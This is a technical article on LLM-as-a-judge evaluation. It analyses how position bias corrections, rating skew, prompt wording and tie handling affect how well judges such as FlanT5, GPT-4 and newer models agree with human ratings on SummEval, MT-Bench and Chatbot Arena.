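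More generally, if the correction is right on a share b of the flipped pairs and leaves the other pairs alone, then

$$\text{gain} = (1 - c)\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Since b is at most 1, the gain is at most (1 − c)/2. In the example, that is 25 points, which would raise the judge's accuracy to 85%. On the remaining 15% of pairs, the judge consistently prefers the worse text, and removing position bias would not change that.

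*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports forced-choice flip rates for newer judges, from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. By the same bound, correcting for position could add at most 12 points for GPT-OSS-120b and 26.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1. A real correction would add much less, because the judge tends to have only a weak preference on the pairs it flips.

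### What the gains say about the flipped pairs

Liusie and colleagues don't report flip rates, but the shares in the second table put a lower limit on them. When a judge picks the same summary in both orders, each slot wins once, so only flips can move the share away from one half. For FlanT5-11B on coherence, the first slot won 21% of comparisons and the second won 79%, averaged over the two prompts. The judge must therefore have flipped on at least 58% of pairs.

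The accuracy formula implies that accuracy on the consistent pairs was at least about 78%, if no more than 42% of pairs were consistent and overall accuracy was 61.6%. This assumes that pairs with tied human ratings, which count towards the shares but not the accuracies, flip about as often as the others. FlanT5-11B was therefore fairly accurate on the pairs it judged consistently, although these were fewer than half of the total. They are probably the easier pairs, so the 78% is a poor guide to how well the judge would do on the rest.

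The size of the gain says more about the rest. Lowering the threshold can turn a verdict for the second slot into a verdict for the first, but never the reverse. To raise the first slot's share from 21% to 50%, the correction has to change exactly 29% of all verdicts. Every change either repairs an error or creates one. If d is the share of verdicts that change and q is the share of those that are right afterwards, then

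$$\text{gain} = d\,q - d\,(1 - q) = d\,(2q - 1)$$

The published figures include both d and the gain, which is enough to solve for q. The table shows q for coherence on SummEval and for two other tasks from the same study. TopicalChat is a set of 60 conversations with six possible replies each, which people rated for "continuity" and other qualities. In WebNLG, models turn structured data into sentences, and the judge picks the one that expresses the data's meaning better.

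| Judge and task | Verdicts changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Changed verdicts that end up right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlanT5-11B, reply continuity | 35% | +13.7 | 70% |
| FlanT5-11B, summary coherence | 29% | +4.6 | 58% |
| Llama2-13B, summary coherence | 20% | +3.2 | 58% |
| FlanT5-3B, summary coherence | 10% | +1.2 | 56% |
| Llama2-7B, summary coherence | 14% | +0.7 | 53% |
| FlanT5-3B, meaning of data | 37% | −0.5 | 49% |

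FlanT5-3B, in the last row, had a severe position bias on this task, picking the first slot in 85% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the prompt. Correcting the bias changed more than a third of the verdicts but barely changed accuracy, which went from 51.8% to 51.3%. The model's probabilities held almost no information about which sentence was better, so the new verdicts were as random as the old ones.

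On reply continuity, FlanT5-11B had a bias of about the same size in the opposite direction, and the correction raised its accuracy from 60.5% to 74.2%. The amount of position bias limits how much accuracy a judge can gain from the correction, but whether it gains any depends on whether its probabilities distinguish better responses from worse ones.

On SummEval, FlanT5-11B got 58% of the verdicts that the correction changed right, only slightly better than chance, compared with about 70% of those it did not change. This is plausible because the correction changes only verdicts with a p between the old cut-off and the new one, where the judge's preference is hardest to separate from its bias.

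### Threshold correction and swap-and-average

Swap-and-average is the more common correction today. Instead of choosing one threshold for a whole dataset, it combines the two orders of each pair. If $p_{XY}$ is the probability that the first text is better when X is shown first and Y second, then X's score is

$$\tilde{p}_{XY} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{XY} + (1 - p_{YX})\right)$$

and X wins if its score is above 0.5. The second term is the probability that X is better when it comes second.

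The two corrections can disagree. The six probabilities from the earlier example could belong to these three pairs:

| Pair | p with X first | p with Y first | Winners at a cut-off of 0.5 | Winners at a threshold of 1/3 | X's averaged score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Y, then X | X both times | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Y, then X | Y, then X | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | X both times | X, then Y | 0.600 |

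Moving the threshold makes the verdict on pair 1 the same in both orders. Pair 2 still flips because its bias is too strong for the shift to correct, and pair 3 now flips because it had no bias to remove. The first slot now wins exactly half of the comparisons, even though two of the three pairs flip. If X is the better text in all three pairs, threshold correction fixes one verdict and makes another wrong, so accuracy stays at four out of six. Swap-and-average gets all three pairs right.

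Swap-and-average never overturns the verdict on a consistent pair, because if a summary has a probability above 0.5 in both orders, its average is above 0.5 too. All of the method's gain therefore comes from flipped pairs, and the bound of (1 − c)/2 applies directly. The bound also holds for threshold correction, but for a different reason. That method changes a share of verdicts equal to the distance between the first slot's share and one half, which is never larger than (1 − c)/2.

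A judge can also flip often without favouring either slot overall. If it picks the first slot in both orders on 20% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on another 20%, the slots win equally often, so threshold correction has nothing to adjust even though 40% of the pairs are flips. This may be part of the reason Llama2-7B gained so little. Its shares with the second prompt were 0.48 on fluency and 0.45 on relevance, which look almost unbiased but don't show how many flips cancelled out.

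The statistical model in *BayesJudge* helps to explain when the two corrections agree. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which are zero when p is 0.5. In simplified notation, the log-odds in favour of X are

$$\ell_{\text{X first}} = \theta + \beta, \qquad \ell_{\text{X second}} = \theta - \beta$$

where θ is the judge's preference for X over Y and β is its bias towards the first slot. The average of the two is θ, and half their difference is β. With only one order, a researcher sees the sum and can't tell a strong preference from a strong bias.

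Multiplying the odds by α adds the same constant to the log-odds of every comparison. If β is the same for every pair, one constant removes it from all of them, and both corrections give the same verdicts. In the table above, β is large for pair 2 and zero for pair 3, so the verdicts differ. *BayesJudge* assumes one β per judge. The shares measured by Liusie and colleagues vary with the dimension and the prompt, which suggests that β should at least be estimated separately for each combination of dimension and prompt.

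Threshold correction needs only one model call for each pair, as long as the order is random, while swap-and-average needs two. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a single bias term, set from the average p, as an alternative to showing both orders. It greatly improved Llama2-7B, whose average p was 0.78, and changed little for Mistral-7B, whose average was 0.51. After the correction, Llama2-7B was the better judge of the two, despite its much stronger bias.

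Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, call the same kind of term a "home advantage", borrowing the name from sport. They estimate it together with the texts' quality scores by finding the values that make the observed comparisons most likely. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), from the same Cambridge group, routinely average over both orders for every judge before they fit any ranking.

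Both corrections need the judge's probabilities. A researcher who has only the written answers can see that a pair has flipped but not which text the judge leans towards. Breaking such ties at random gives 50% accuracy on the flipped pairs, the same as before correction.

### The smaller effect on rankings

Liusie and colleagues also ranked each article's 16 summaries by the share of comparisons they won, and calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the human ratings. Here the correction did much less:

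| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlanT5-3B | 0.512 → 0.518 | 0.471 → 0.469 | 0.325 → 0.330 | 0.448 → 0.453 |
| FlanT5-11B | 0.442 → 0.453 | 0.372 → 0.397 | 0.302 → 0.307 | 0.434 → 0.447 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.294 → 0.288 | 0.246 → 0.248 | 0.197 → 0.197 | 0.352 → 0.355 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.409 → 0.428 | 0.399 → 0.403 | 0.308 → 0.319 | 0.453 → 0.471 |

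The average change in correlation is 0.007 and the largest is 0.025. FlanT5-11B's accuracy on fluency rose by 5.6 points, but its correlation rose by only 0.005.

This happens because a flipped pair gives one win to each summary and so works like a draw, which leaves the ranking to depend on the pairs the judge decided consistently. Each summary has 15 opponents, so there are usually enough consistent pairs to put the summaries in much the same order as the corrected verdicts would.

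Draws throw away information. In the extreme case, as Liusie and colleagues point out, a judge that always picks the first response gives every candidate the same number of wins, so they all appear equally good. A milder version of this problem affects small sets of candidates. On TopicalChat, where each reply has only five rivals, correcting FlanT5-11B for position raised its correlation on continuity from 0.422 to 0.595.

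Liusie and colleagues also found that debiasing helped more when the judge made only some of the 240 comparisons for an article. A summary may then appear mostly in the favoured slot by chance, so its wins partly reflect its position. In the later *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, where the judges compared each pair in both orders, replacing wins with average probabilities also helped most when there were few comparisons. FlanT5-3B's correlation, averaged over the four dimensions, rose from 0.341 to 0.384 with 48 comparisons per article, but only from 0.436 to 0.443 with all 240.

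Correcting for position therefore helps little when a researcher is ranking many texts and can run every comparison in both orders. It is more useful for getting the verdict on one particular pair, because no other comparisons can offset a verdict that flips with the order of the texts.

### The errors that remained

After the correction, between 30% and 40% of the coherence verdicts were still wrong, depending on the judge. For FlanT5-11B, the judge whose overall accuracy improved most, the coherence error rate fell from 38.4% to 33.8%, so position bias accounted for about one in eight of its original coherence errors.

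Liusie and colleagues suggested that stronger position bias might explain why the larger models were no better than FlanT5-3B. On SummEval this is only partly true. Before the correction, FlanT5-11B trailed FlanT5-3B by 7.0 points on coherence, 11.7 on consistency, 7.9 on fluency and 3.9 on relevance. The correction closed about half of the gap or more on every dimension, but FlanT5-11B still trailed by 3.6, 5.4, 2.9 and 0.4 points respectively.

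The suggestion is much better supported on TopicalChat. FlanT5-11B was behind on three of the four qualities before the correction for position bias and ahead on all four afterwards, with 74.4% accuracy against 65.6% on how engaging a reply is. Someone choosing a judge by uncorrected accuracy would have picked the wrong model for dialogue, but the right one for summaries.

More comparisons didn't remove the remaining errors either. Liusie and colleagues took between 2 and 16 of an article's summaries at random, had FlanT5-3B compare all of them with one another on coherence, and ranked them by wins. They then checked how often the ranking put a pair in the same order as the human ratings, and how often it matched the judge's own final ranking of all 16:

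| Summaries ranked together | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with human ratings (%) | 68.0 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| Agreement with the judge's final ranking (%) | 84.0 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 100 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 2 to 240 raised agreement with people by less than three points. The judge converged on a stable ranking, but that ranking ordered about 29% of pairs the opposite way from people. These errors were systematic, since independent errors would have largely cancelled out over so many comparisons.

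Some of those pairs may reflect errors in the human ratings. If the human labels were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent of the judge's, a measured accuracy of 70.9% would mean that the judge was right on about 80% of pairs. The judge would still prefer the worse summary in about one pair in five, and so consistently that neither a new threshold nor more comparisons would change its preference.

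The wording of the prompt accounts for some of the remaining variation. Zhou and colleagues applied swap-and-average to Llama-3 8B's coherence judgements on SummEval. This brought each slot's share of wins much closer to one half, but the agreement score still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 across instructions with the same meaning. Averaging the two orders also doesn't make a judge's preferences consistent with one another. As Qian and colleagues point out, a judge may prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking of the three can match all of those preferences.

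## Why accuracy differs between coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance

After the correction for position bias, FlanT5-3B still had an accuracy of 82% on consistency and only 69% on fluency, although the same three experts had rated the same summaries on both. Position bias therefore doesn't explain why judges do better on some quality dimensions than on others. The experts may have given most summaries the same fluency rating or disagreed about it. The judge could also have used a different definition of fluency from the experts, or applied one general impression of quality to all four dimensions.

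### Negative agreement on fluency

Haldar and colleagues found the most striking failure on fluency. They used two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, to score all 1,600 SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. Each dimension had its own prompt, which defined the dimension and described every score. The judge's score was the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each and rounded to a whole number.

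They compared these scores with the median expert rating using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The table gives the results on 320 test summaries. The last column shows each expert's agreement with the median of the other two, averaged over the three experts, on all 1,600 summaries.

| Dimension | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
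| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The crowd workers' median ratings also had a negative alpha on fluency, at −0.39 over the full collection.

A negative alpha makes it sound as if the judges preferred badly written summaries. They didn't. Alpha depends on the level of the scores as well as their order:

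$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose the experts rate four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a harsh judge gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2. The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two ratings of the same summary, which is 4. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the eight ratings, which is 2.71. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.71, or −0.47. But the judge puts the fourth summary below the other three, just as the experts do, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. (Haldar and colleagues use a version of alpha that measures distances by rank. It gives the same result here.)

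Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 were similarly harsh judges of fluency. The median expert rating was 5 on 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts on only 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, and when they differed, the models usually scored lower.

The order of the scores was much better than their level. Before rounding, the judges' fluency scores had a positive rank correlation with the expert ratings, with a Kendall's tau-b of 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5. These values look low partly because tau-b, unlike the simple tau, falls when many human ratings are tied. If the judge's own scores never tie, and t is the share of pairs with equal expert ratings, then

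$$\tau_b = (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)\sqrt{1 - t}$$

With 86% of summaries rated 5, about three quarters of all pairs are tied. The formula then implies a pairwise accuracy of about 75% for Gemma 3 and 80% for Qwen 3.5. For coherence, the published rating counts only narrow t to between 20% and 50%, which puts both judges between 73% and 81%. These estimates include pairs of summaries from different articles, so they aren't comparable with FlanT5-3B's figures. They do suggest that both judges order summaries by fluency about as well as by coherence, although the alphas don't show this.

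### Ratings bunched at the top

Bunched ratings are an obvious possible explanation, since they leave few untied pairs and many small gaps between ratings. Haldar and colleagues report how many of 1,280 summaries had a high or low median expert rating. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the chance that two summaries drawn at random come from different groups.

| Dimension | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 1 to 3 | Pairs with one from each group |
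| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 622 | 658 | 50% |
| Consistency | 1,155 | 125 | 18% |
| Fluency | 1,160 | 120 | 17% |
| Relevance | 889 | 391 | 42% |

Consistency and fluency are almost equally skewed, so skew alone can't explain why judges do well on one and badly on the other.

Skew distorts comparisons between statistics. FlanT5-3B's accuracy was 12 points higher on consistency than on coherence, but its rank correlation was lower (0.47 against 0.51), because accuracy leaves out the many tied pairs. Skew can also make a useless judge look accurate. A judge that called every summary good would be right on 91% of them for fluency and 49% for coherence. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a test of 16 small judges, also divides SummEval's ratings at 4, but it reports Cohen's kappa, which would be 0 for that judge on both dimensions.

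When most summaries have top marks, a typical untied pair contains one good summary and one flawed one. How hard the pair is to judge depends on how serious the flaw is. In one summary that Haldar and colleagues reprint, the pundit Paul Merson comes on as a late substitute in a football match, when the player was Andros Townsend. All three experts gave it 1 for consistency, but they gave it 4, 2 and 3 for fluency. If this is typical, a factual error produces a large difference in ratings that experts agree on, while clumsy writing produces a smaller one that they disagree about. A single summary can't establish that, and a count of rating gaps by dimension would be a better test.

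### Disagreement among the experts

The experts agree more about consistency than about fluency, with an alpha of 0.75 against 0.57. Noisier labels lower a judge's measured accuracy when its errors are independent of the experts' errors, so some of the difference in accuracy between the two dimensions probably comes from noise in the experts' labels.

FlanT5-3B's corrected accuracy was highest on consistency, followed by coherence, fluency and relevance, which is also the order of expert agreement on the four dimensions. The other three judges in that experiment also did best on consistency, but their second-best dimension was relevance, where the experts agreed least. Differences in expert agreement therefore help to explain why accuracy was highest on consistency, but explain little about the other three dimensions.

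On relevance, both of the newer judges agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. But the comparison favored the judges, because they were compared with the median of three ratings, which is less noisy and so easier to match than the median of two used for each expert.

Fluency labels may be getting noisier as the texts improve. SummEval's 16 systems predate current language models and make more surface errors. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) used an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, to measure agreement on stories by newer models. Human raters' agreement with each other was 0.83 on creativity and 0.48 on fluency. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with people ranged from 0.51 to 0.79 on creativity and from 0.38 to 0.53 on fluency. The paper's explanation is that modern models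 rarely make grammatical errors, so raters judge fluency by their own taste in style.

### Prompts that define fluency differently

Some early results on fluency came from a faulty prompt. G-Eval, a widely used 2023 method for scoring texts with a language model, was released with prompts for SummEval. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that the fluency prompt used different criteria from the human raters and asked for a score from 1 to 3, while the raters had used 1 to 5. When ChatGPT analysed each summary before scoring it, this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation between its scores and the human ratings.

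When Chiang and Lee wrote a new prompt with the original scale and definition, fluency was no longer ChatGPT's weakest dimension. ChatGPT's correlation with the human ratings was 0.48 on fluency, compared with 0.64 on coherence, 0.54 on consistency and 0.44 on relevance.

Other prompts also depart from the original. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared the fluency prompts in three papers that use SummEval. Only one repeated the definition the raters had, and it labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a word for a speech disorder. Another gave no definition, and neither did the short pairwise prompt that Liusie and colleagues used. The human raters also saw five summaries at a time, while a judge usually gets one or two.

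This kind of mismatch may have produced the negative alphas. Haldar and colleagues prompted the judge to penalise formatting problems and capitalisation errors, but SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, so a judge that followed the prompt would mark all of them down. Haldar and colleagues say that the experts had the same wording. However, the instructions that Chehbouni and colleagues reprint cover only whether sentences are "well-written and grammatically correct", and the experts' many 5s suggest that they ignored the missing capitals.

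Haldar and colleagues mention the lower case as a possible contributor but didn't test a prompt without the capitalisation rule. If the lower case is the cause, it matters little for pairwise accuracy, because both summaries in a pair share it.

Better definitions may not help a judge much. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 five versions of each definition, from a bare name to a detailed description, and the model scored texts almost the same way each time. But human annotators gave the expected answers most often (94.4% of the time) with the detailed version. This doesn't contradict Chiang and Lee, because Hu and colleagues' versions differed mainly in detail, while G-Eval's prompt had a different scale and different criteria.

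### One general impression of quality

A judge can also fail on one dimension because it is judging another. In the Buckingham Palace example, a judge that rated the "camera" summary better overall, and so chose it on every dimension, would agree with the experts on all of them except fluency, where they preferred "manhole".

Hu and colleagues first noticed signs that GPT-3.5 was confusing the dimensions on SummEval. Its scores for different dimensions correlated with one another much more strongly than the experts' ratings did. Its scores for one dimension sometimes matched the experts' ratings of a different dimension better than their ratings of the same one.

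To test the idea directly, they took 1,000 good texts and had GPT-4 damage each one in 18 ways, each meant to affect only certain qualities. Forty people checked a sample to confirm which qualities each change should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts. The table shows how many points its scores fell for three of the changes. "Non-contradiction" is the closest match to SummEval's consistency.

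| Change to the text | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A false statement lowered a text's fluency score by 2.8 points, even though its sentences were still well formed. A judge like this would tend to pick the wrong summary on fluency whenever the better-written one contains a factual error. The judge has a different weakness on coherence. It barely changed any score when the sentences were put in the wrong order.

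GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores it should have lowered, but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained to evaluate text, did worst at both. Results improved only slightly and inconsistently when the judge was told to consider only the stated criterion, list the relevant errors first, or check its own evaluation. All three models are now old, and the tests used scores rather than pairwise comparisons, so the results don't show how often a current pairwise judge makes this mistake.

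Language-model judges confuse the dimensions much more when they score several at once. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 give all four scores in one answer, its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence fell from 0.40 when coherence came first in the answer to 0.37 when it came last.

Separate prompts avoid this problem, but a judge's irrelevant preference can still affect every dimension. Stureborg and colleagues measured each summary's perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable. On all four dimensions, the summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 were more predictable than those the experts rated 5. For coherence, average perplexity fell from 8.15 among summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 to 5.34 among those it rated 5. For the experts, it fell only from 6.80 to 6.36.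 If GPT-4 favours predictable text whichever dimension it is rating, its rankings on different dimensions will resemble one another more than they should.

The evidence on newer judges is mixed. Haldar and colleagues calculated alpha between each judge's scores on different dimensions and found averages of 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, close to the experts' 0.05. They conclude that the judges separate the dimensions about as sharply as experts do. But alpha also falls when scores on one dimension are lower overall than scores on another. Gemma 3's alpha between consistency and fluency was −0.42, which could mean only that it gave higher scores on one than on the other. Low alphas are therefore weak evidence that a judge ranks summaries differently on each dimension.

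Their analysis of the models' internal activations is more convincing. They used sparse autoencoders to break these activations down into many separate features, then picked out the features that distinguish good summaries from bad ones on each dimension. For Qwen 3.5, the sets of features found in two halves of the data overlapped by 83% for the same dimension and 40% for different dimensions. For Gemma 3, the figures were 86% and 62%. Both judges seem to represent each dimension differently from the others, although Gemma 3's sets still overlap a lot across dimensions.

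### Fluency information that the score leaves out

The same features can help to show whether the judges lack information about fluency or fail to report it. Haldar and colleagues trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the expert rating from a few dozen features recorded just before the judge gives its score. As a comparison, they also fitted the judge's output to the expert ratings in two ways. One rescaled the scores without reversing the order of any two summaries, and the other used all five score probabilities. These are the alphas for fluency:

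| Basis of the fluency rating | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's own score | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| The score, rescaled | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| All five score probabilities | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Internal features | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Rescaling accounts for most of the improvement. It corrects the harshness but never changes which summary in a pair scores higher, so it wouldn't help a pairwise judge. The further rise, from 0.29 to about 0.6, could matter for pairwise accuracy because it requires information that the score doesn't contain.

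The probes had some advantages over the judge. They were trained on 1,280 expert ratings, while the judge was given none. Summaries from all 16 systems also appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could partly learn which systems write well. Haldar and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the result, since a probe that used 13 surface properties of the text, such as sentence length and punctuation, had an alpha of −0.07 on fluency. They also note that the judge may not use these features when it produces a score. Even so, the probe results are some evidence that part of the error on fluency comes from how the judge reports its assessment.

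### Results for newer models

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, give pairwise agreement by dimension for much stronger judges. Five models and a human writer each summarised documents from five datasets, and three crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The same five models then acted as judges. For each document, the six summaries form 15 pairs, and the table shows how often the judge's scores favoured the summary that most of the raters preferred, in per cent:

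| Judge | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 78.3 | 75.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 73.4 | 75.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79.2 | 76.8 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| Average | 81.3 | 78.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 |

The judges again agreed with people more on content than on form, perhaps partly because the summaries differed more in the quality of their content. In a subset of 120 documents, people rated the human summary about 0.38 points above the average model summary on informativeness and 0.34 points above it on faithfulness. They rated the average model summary higher on coherence and conciseness, but by less than 0.1 points. Agreement was higher on the dimensions with larger gaps, although only five of the 15 pairs include the human summary.

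These percentages are derived from scores, and a judge that compared two summaries directly might do better or worse. They are also lower than the rank correlations Liu and colleagues report would suggest. GPT-5.4's tau of 0.78 on informativeness would correspond to an accuracy of 89% if there were no ties, so the two statistics probably treat ties in the human ratings differently. The study did not measure fluency, and there seem to be no published pairwise accuracies by dimension for the frontier models released since.

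Agreement on stories can be much weaker than this. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on 11 subjective qualities of human-written stories. Only elaboration, or how much detail a story has, had a tau-b above 0.30. Creativity had a tau-b of 0.23, and the correlation was not statistically significant for four of the qualities. One of these was surprise, for which even a perfect score from the judge did not help predict how a human reader would rate the story.

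## Agreement with people who chose between two answers directly

Most of the figures so far come from ratings that researchers turned into pairs, but the best-known result about LLM judges comes from people choosing directly between two answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time when it compared chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. Both rates depend heavily on leaving out ties.

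### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench voters

The 58 MT-Bench voters came from more than ten universities. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers, though they weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of each question. Each voter compared answers to at least 20 randomly chosen questions and earned about $35 an hour. They read nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, including a request to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions and look at a reference solution for some, such as maths and reasoning questions.

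GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders. If it picked different answers in the two orders, Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie, a rule called swap-and-tie in what follows. They then calculated how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen voter gave the same verdict, first with ties included and then using only the cases where both named a winner. Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, which they counted separately:

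| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a voter, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two voters, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a voter, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two voters, follow-up | 67% | 82% |

Excluding ties by itself raises GPT-4's agreement with people by 19 percentage points. Part of the increase occurs because the agreement expected from guessing rises from 33% to 50%. But a large difference remains after correcting for chance at those levels, with a kappa of 0.49 when ties are included and 0.70 when they are excluded.

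The paper also gives the number of votes behind each percentage, which makes it possible to work out what happened in the cases that drop out. For the first question there were 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a voter, and both named a winner in 859 of them. An agreement of 85% on those 859 is about 730 matching winners. An agreement of 66% on all 1,343 is about 886 matching verdicts, so the other 156 must be cases where both called a tie. The same arithmetic works for pairs of voters:

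| Outcome, first question | GPT-4 and a voter | Two voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both name the same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both call a tie | 12% | 9% |
| One calls a tie, the other names a winner | 24% | 24% |
| They name opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

GPT-4 and the voters rarely chose opposite answers. In most of their disagreements, one picked a winner and the other called a tie, and the same was true when voters disagreed with each other.

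This breakdown also gives a rough estimate of agreement under a forced choice. If everyone who called a tie had flipped a coin instead, half of the comparisons with a tie in them would have ended in agreement, and overall agreement would have been about 72% between GPT-4 and a voter and 71% between two voters. GPT-4's agreement with voters could therefore be reported as 66%, 72% or 85% from the same verdicts. The 72% figure is the one to compare with later studies that didn't allow ties.

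Zheng and colleagues also showed voters GPT-4's judgement whenever it differed from their own. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This suggests that many disagreements were over close calls. The result is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was right, since the voters saw a fluent explanation for GPT-4's choice but none for their own.

Agreement also depends on who votes. The researchers voted on some of the questions themselves. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of first questions but with the recruited voters on 83%.

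### What the tie rule hides on Chatbot Arena

For Chatbot Arena, Zheng and colleagues took a random sample of 3,000 votes and compared three judges with the visitors who had cast them. There is no human–human figure here, because each visitor voted on a conversation of their own. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages and vote counts, are shares of all comparisons:

| Judge | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties left out | Same winner as the visitor | Opposite winner |
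| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 55% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 42% | 9% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 40% | 8% |

GPT-4 picked the same winner as the visitor far more often than the other two judges did. The three look almost equally good when ties are left out, because the weaker judges more often picked no winner. This often happened because their verdict changed with the order of the answers, and swap-and-tie turned it into a tie.

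The third column therefore leaves out most of the effect of position bias. Swap-and-tie counts a verdict as a tie if it flips when the answers are swapped, and the calculation then excludes ties. GPT-4's well-known 85% is its accuracy on only the pairs where it had a stable preference and the voter also had a preference.

### What the labels mean in different test sets

MT-Bench labels record which answer a fairly careful reader preferred on a question somebody else wrote, while Chatbot Arena labels record which answer satisfied the person who asked. The asker knows best what they wanted, but may not know whether a confident answer to a medical or legal question is true.

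Other test sets use labels that don't depend on taste. LLMBar pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that doesn't. In its adversarial part, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction has some superficial appeal, such as a more polished style or a more engaging tone. A judge that relied on polish might agree with Arena votes quite often, because polished answers are often better, but score below chance on these pairs.

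RewardBench is a collection of pairs from many sources, including LLMBar and MT-Bench. It was designed for reward models, which score answers during the training of other language models, but researchers also use it to test LLM judges. The pairs cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the labels follow from how a pair was made, for example by putting a correct program next to one with a bug, so an overall score on RewardBench mixes human preference with correctness. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) measures the two separately, using votes from Chatbot Arena for preference and questions with checkable answers for correctness.

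*JudgeBench* (2024) contains only pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. In one of its tests, GPT-4o answered each question itself before comparing the two given answers. It scored between 51%, about chance, and 75%, depending on the kind of question. The judge often couldn't tell which answer was right, and label noise can't explain much of that, since the labels record facts.

### How one judge can score 90% and 65%

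The mix of easy and hard pairs has a large effect on agreement, even when all the labels come from the same people. Zheng and colleagues split their MT-Bench results by the pair of models that wrote the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with voters about 70% of the time when the two models won about equally often, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much stronger.

A simple model of voting shows that part of this pattern has nothing to do with the judge. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, assume that every item being compared has a score for how much people like it, and that the difference between two scores determines how the votes split:

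$$P(\text{a person prefers X to Y}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_X - s_Y)}}$$

If two texts' scores differ by 3, 95% of people prefer the higher-scoring one. If they differ by 0.4, only 60% do. When each pair has one voter, a perfect judge that always picks the higher-scoring text will therefore agree with the voter on 95% of the first kind of pair and 60% of the second.

If 85% of the pairs in a test set have the large difference and 15% have the small one, that judge agrees with people on 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 90%, of the pairs. If the proportions are reversed, it agrees on about 65%, even though it makes no mistakes on either set.

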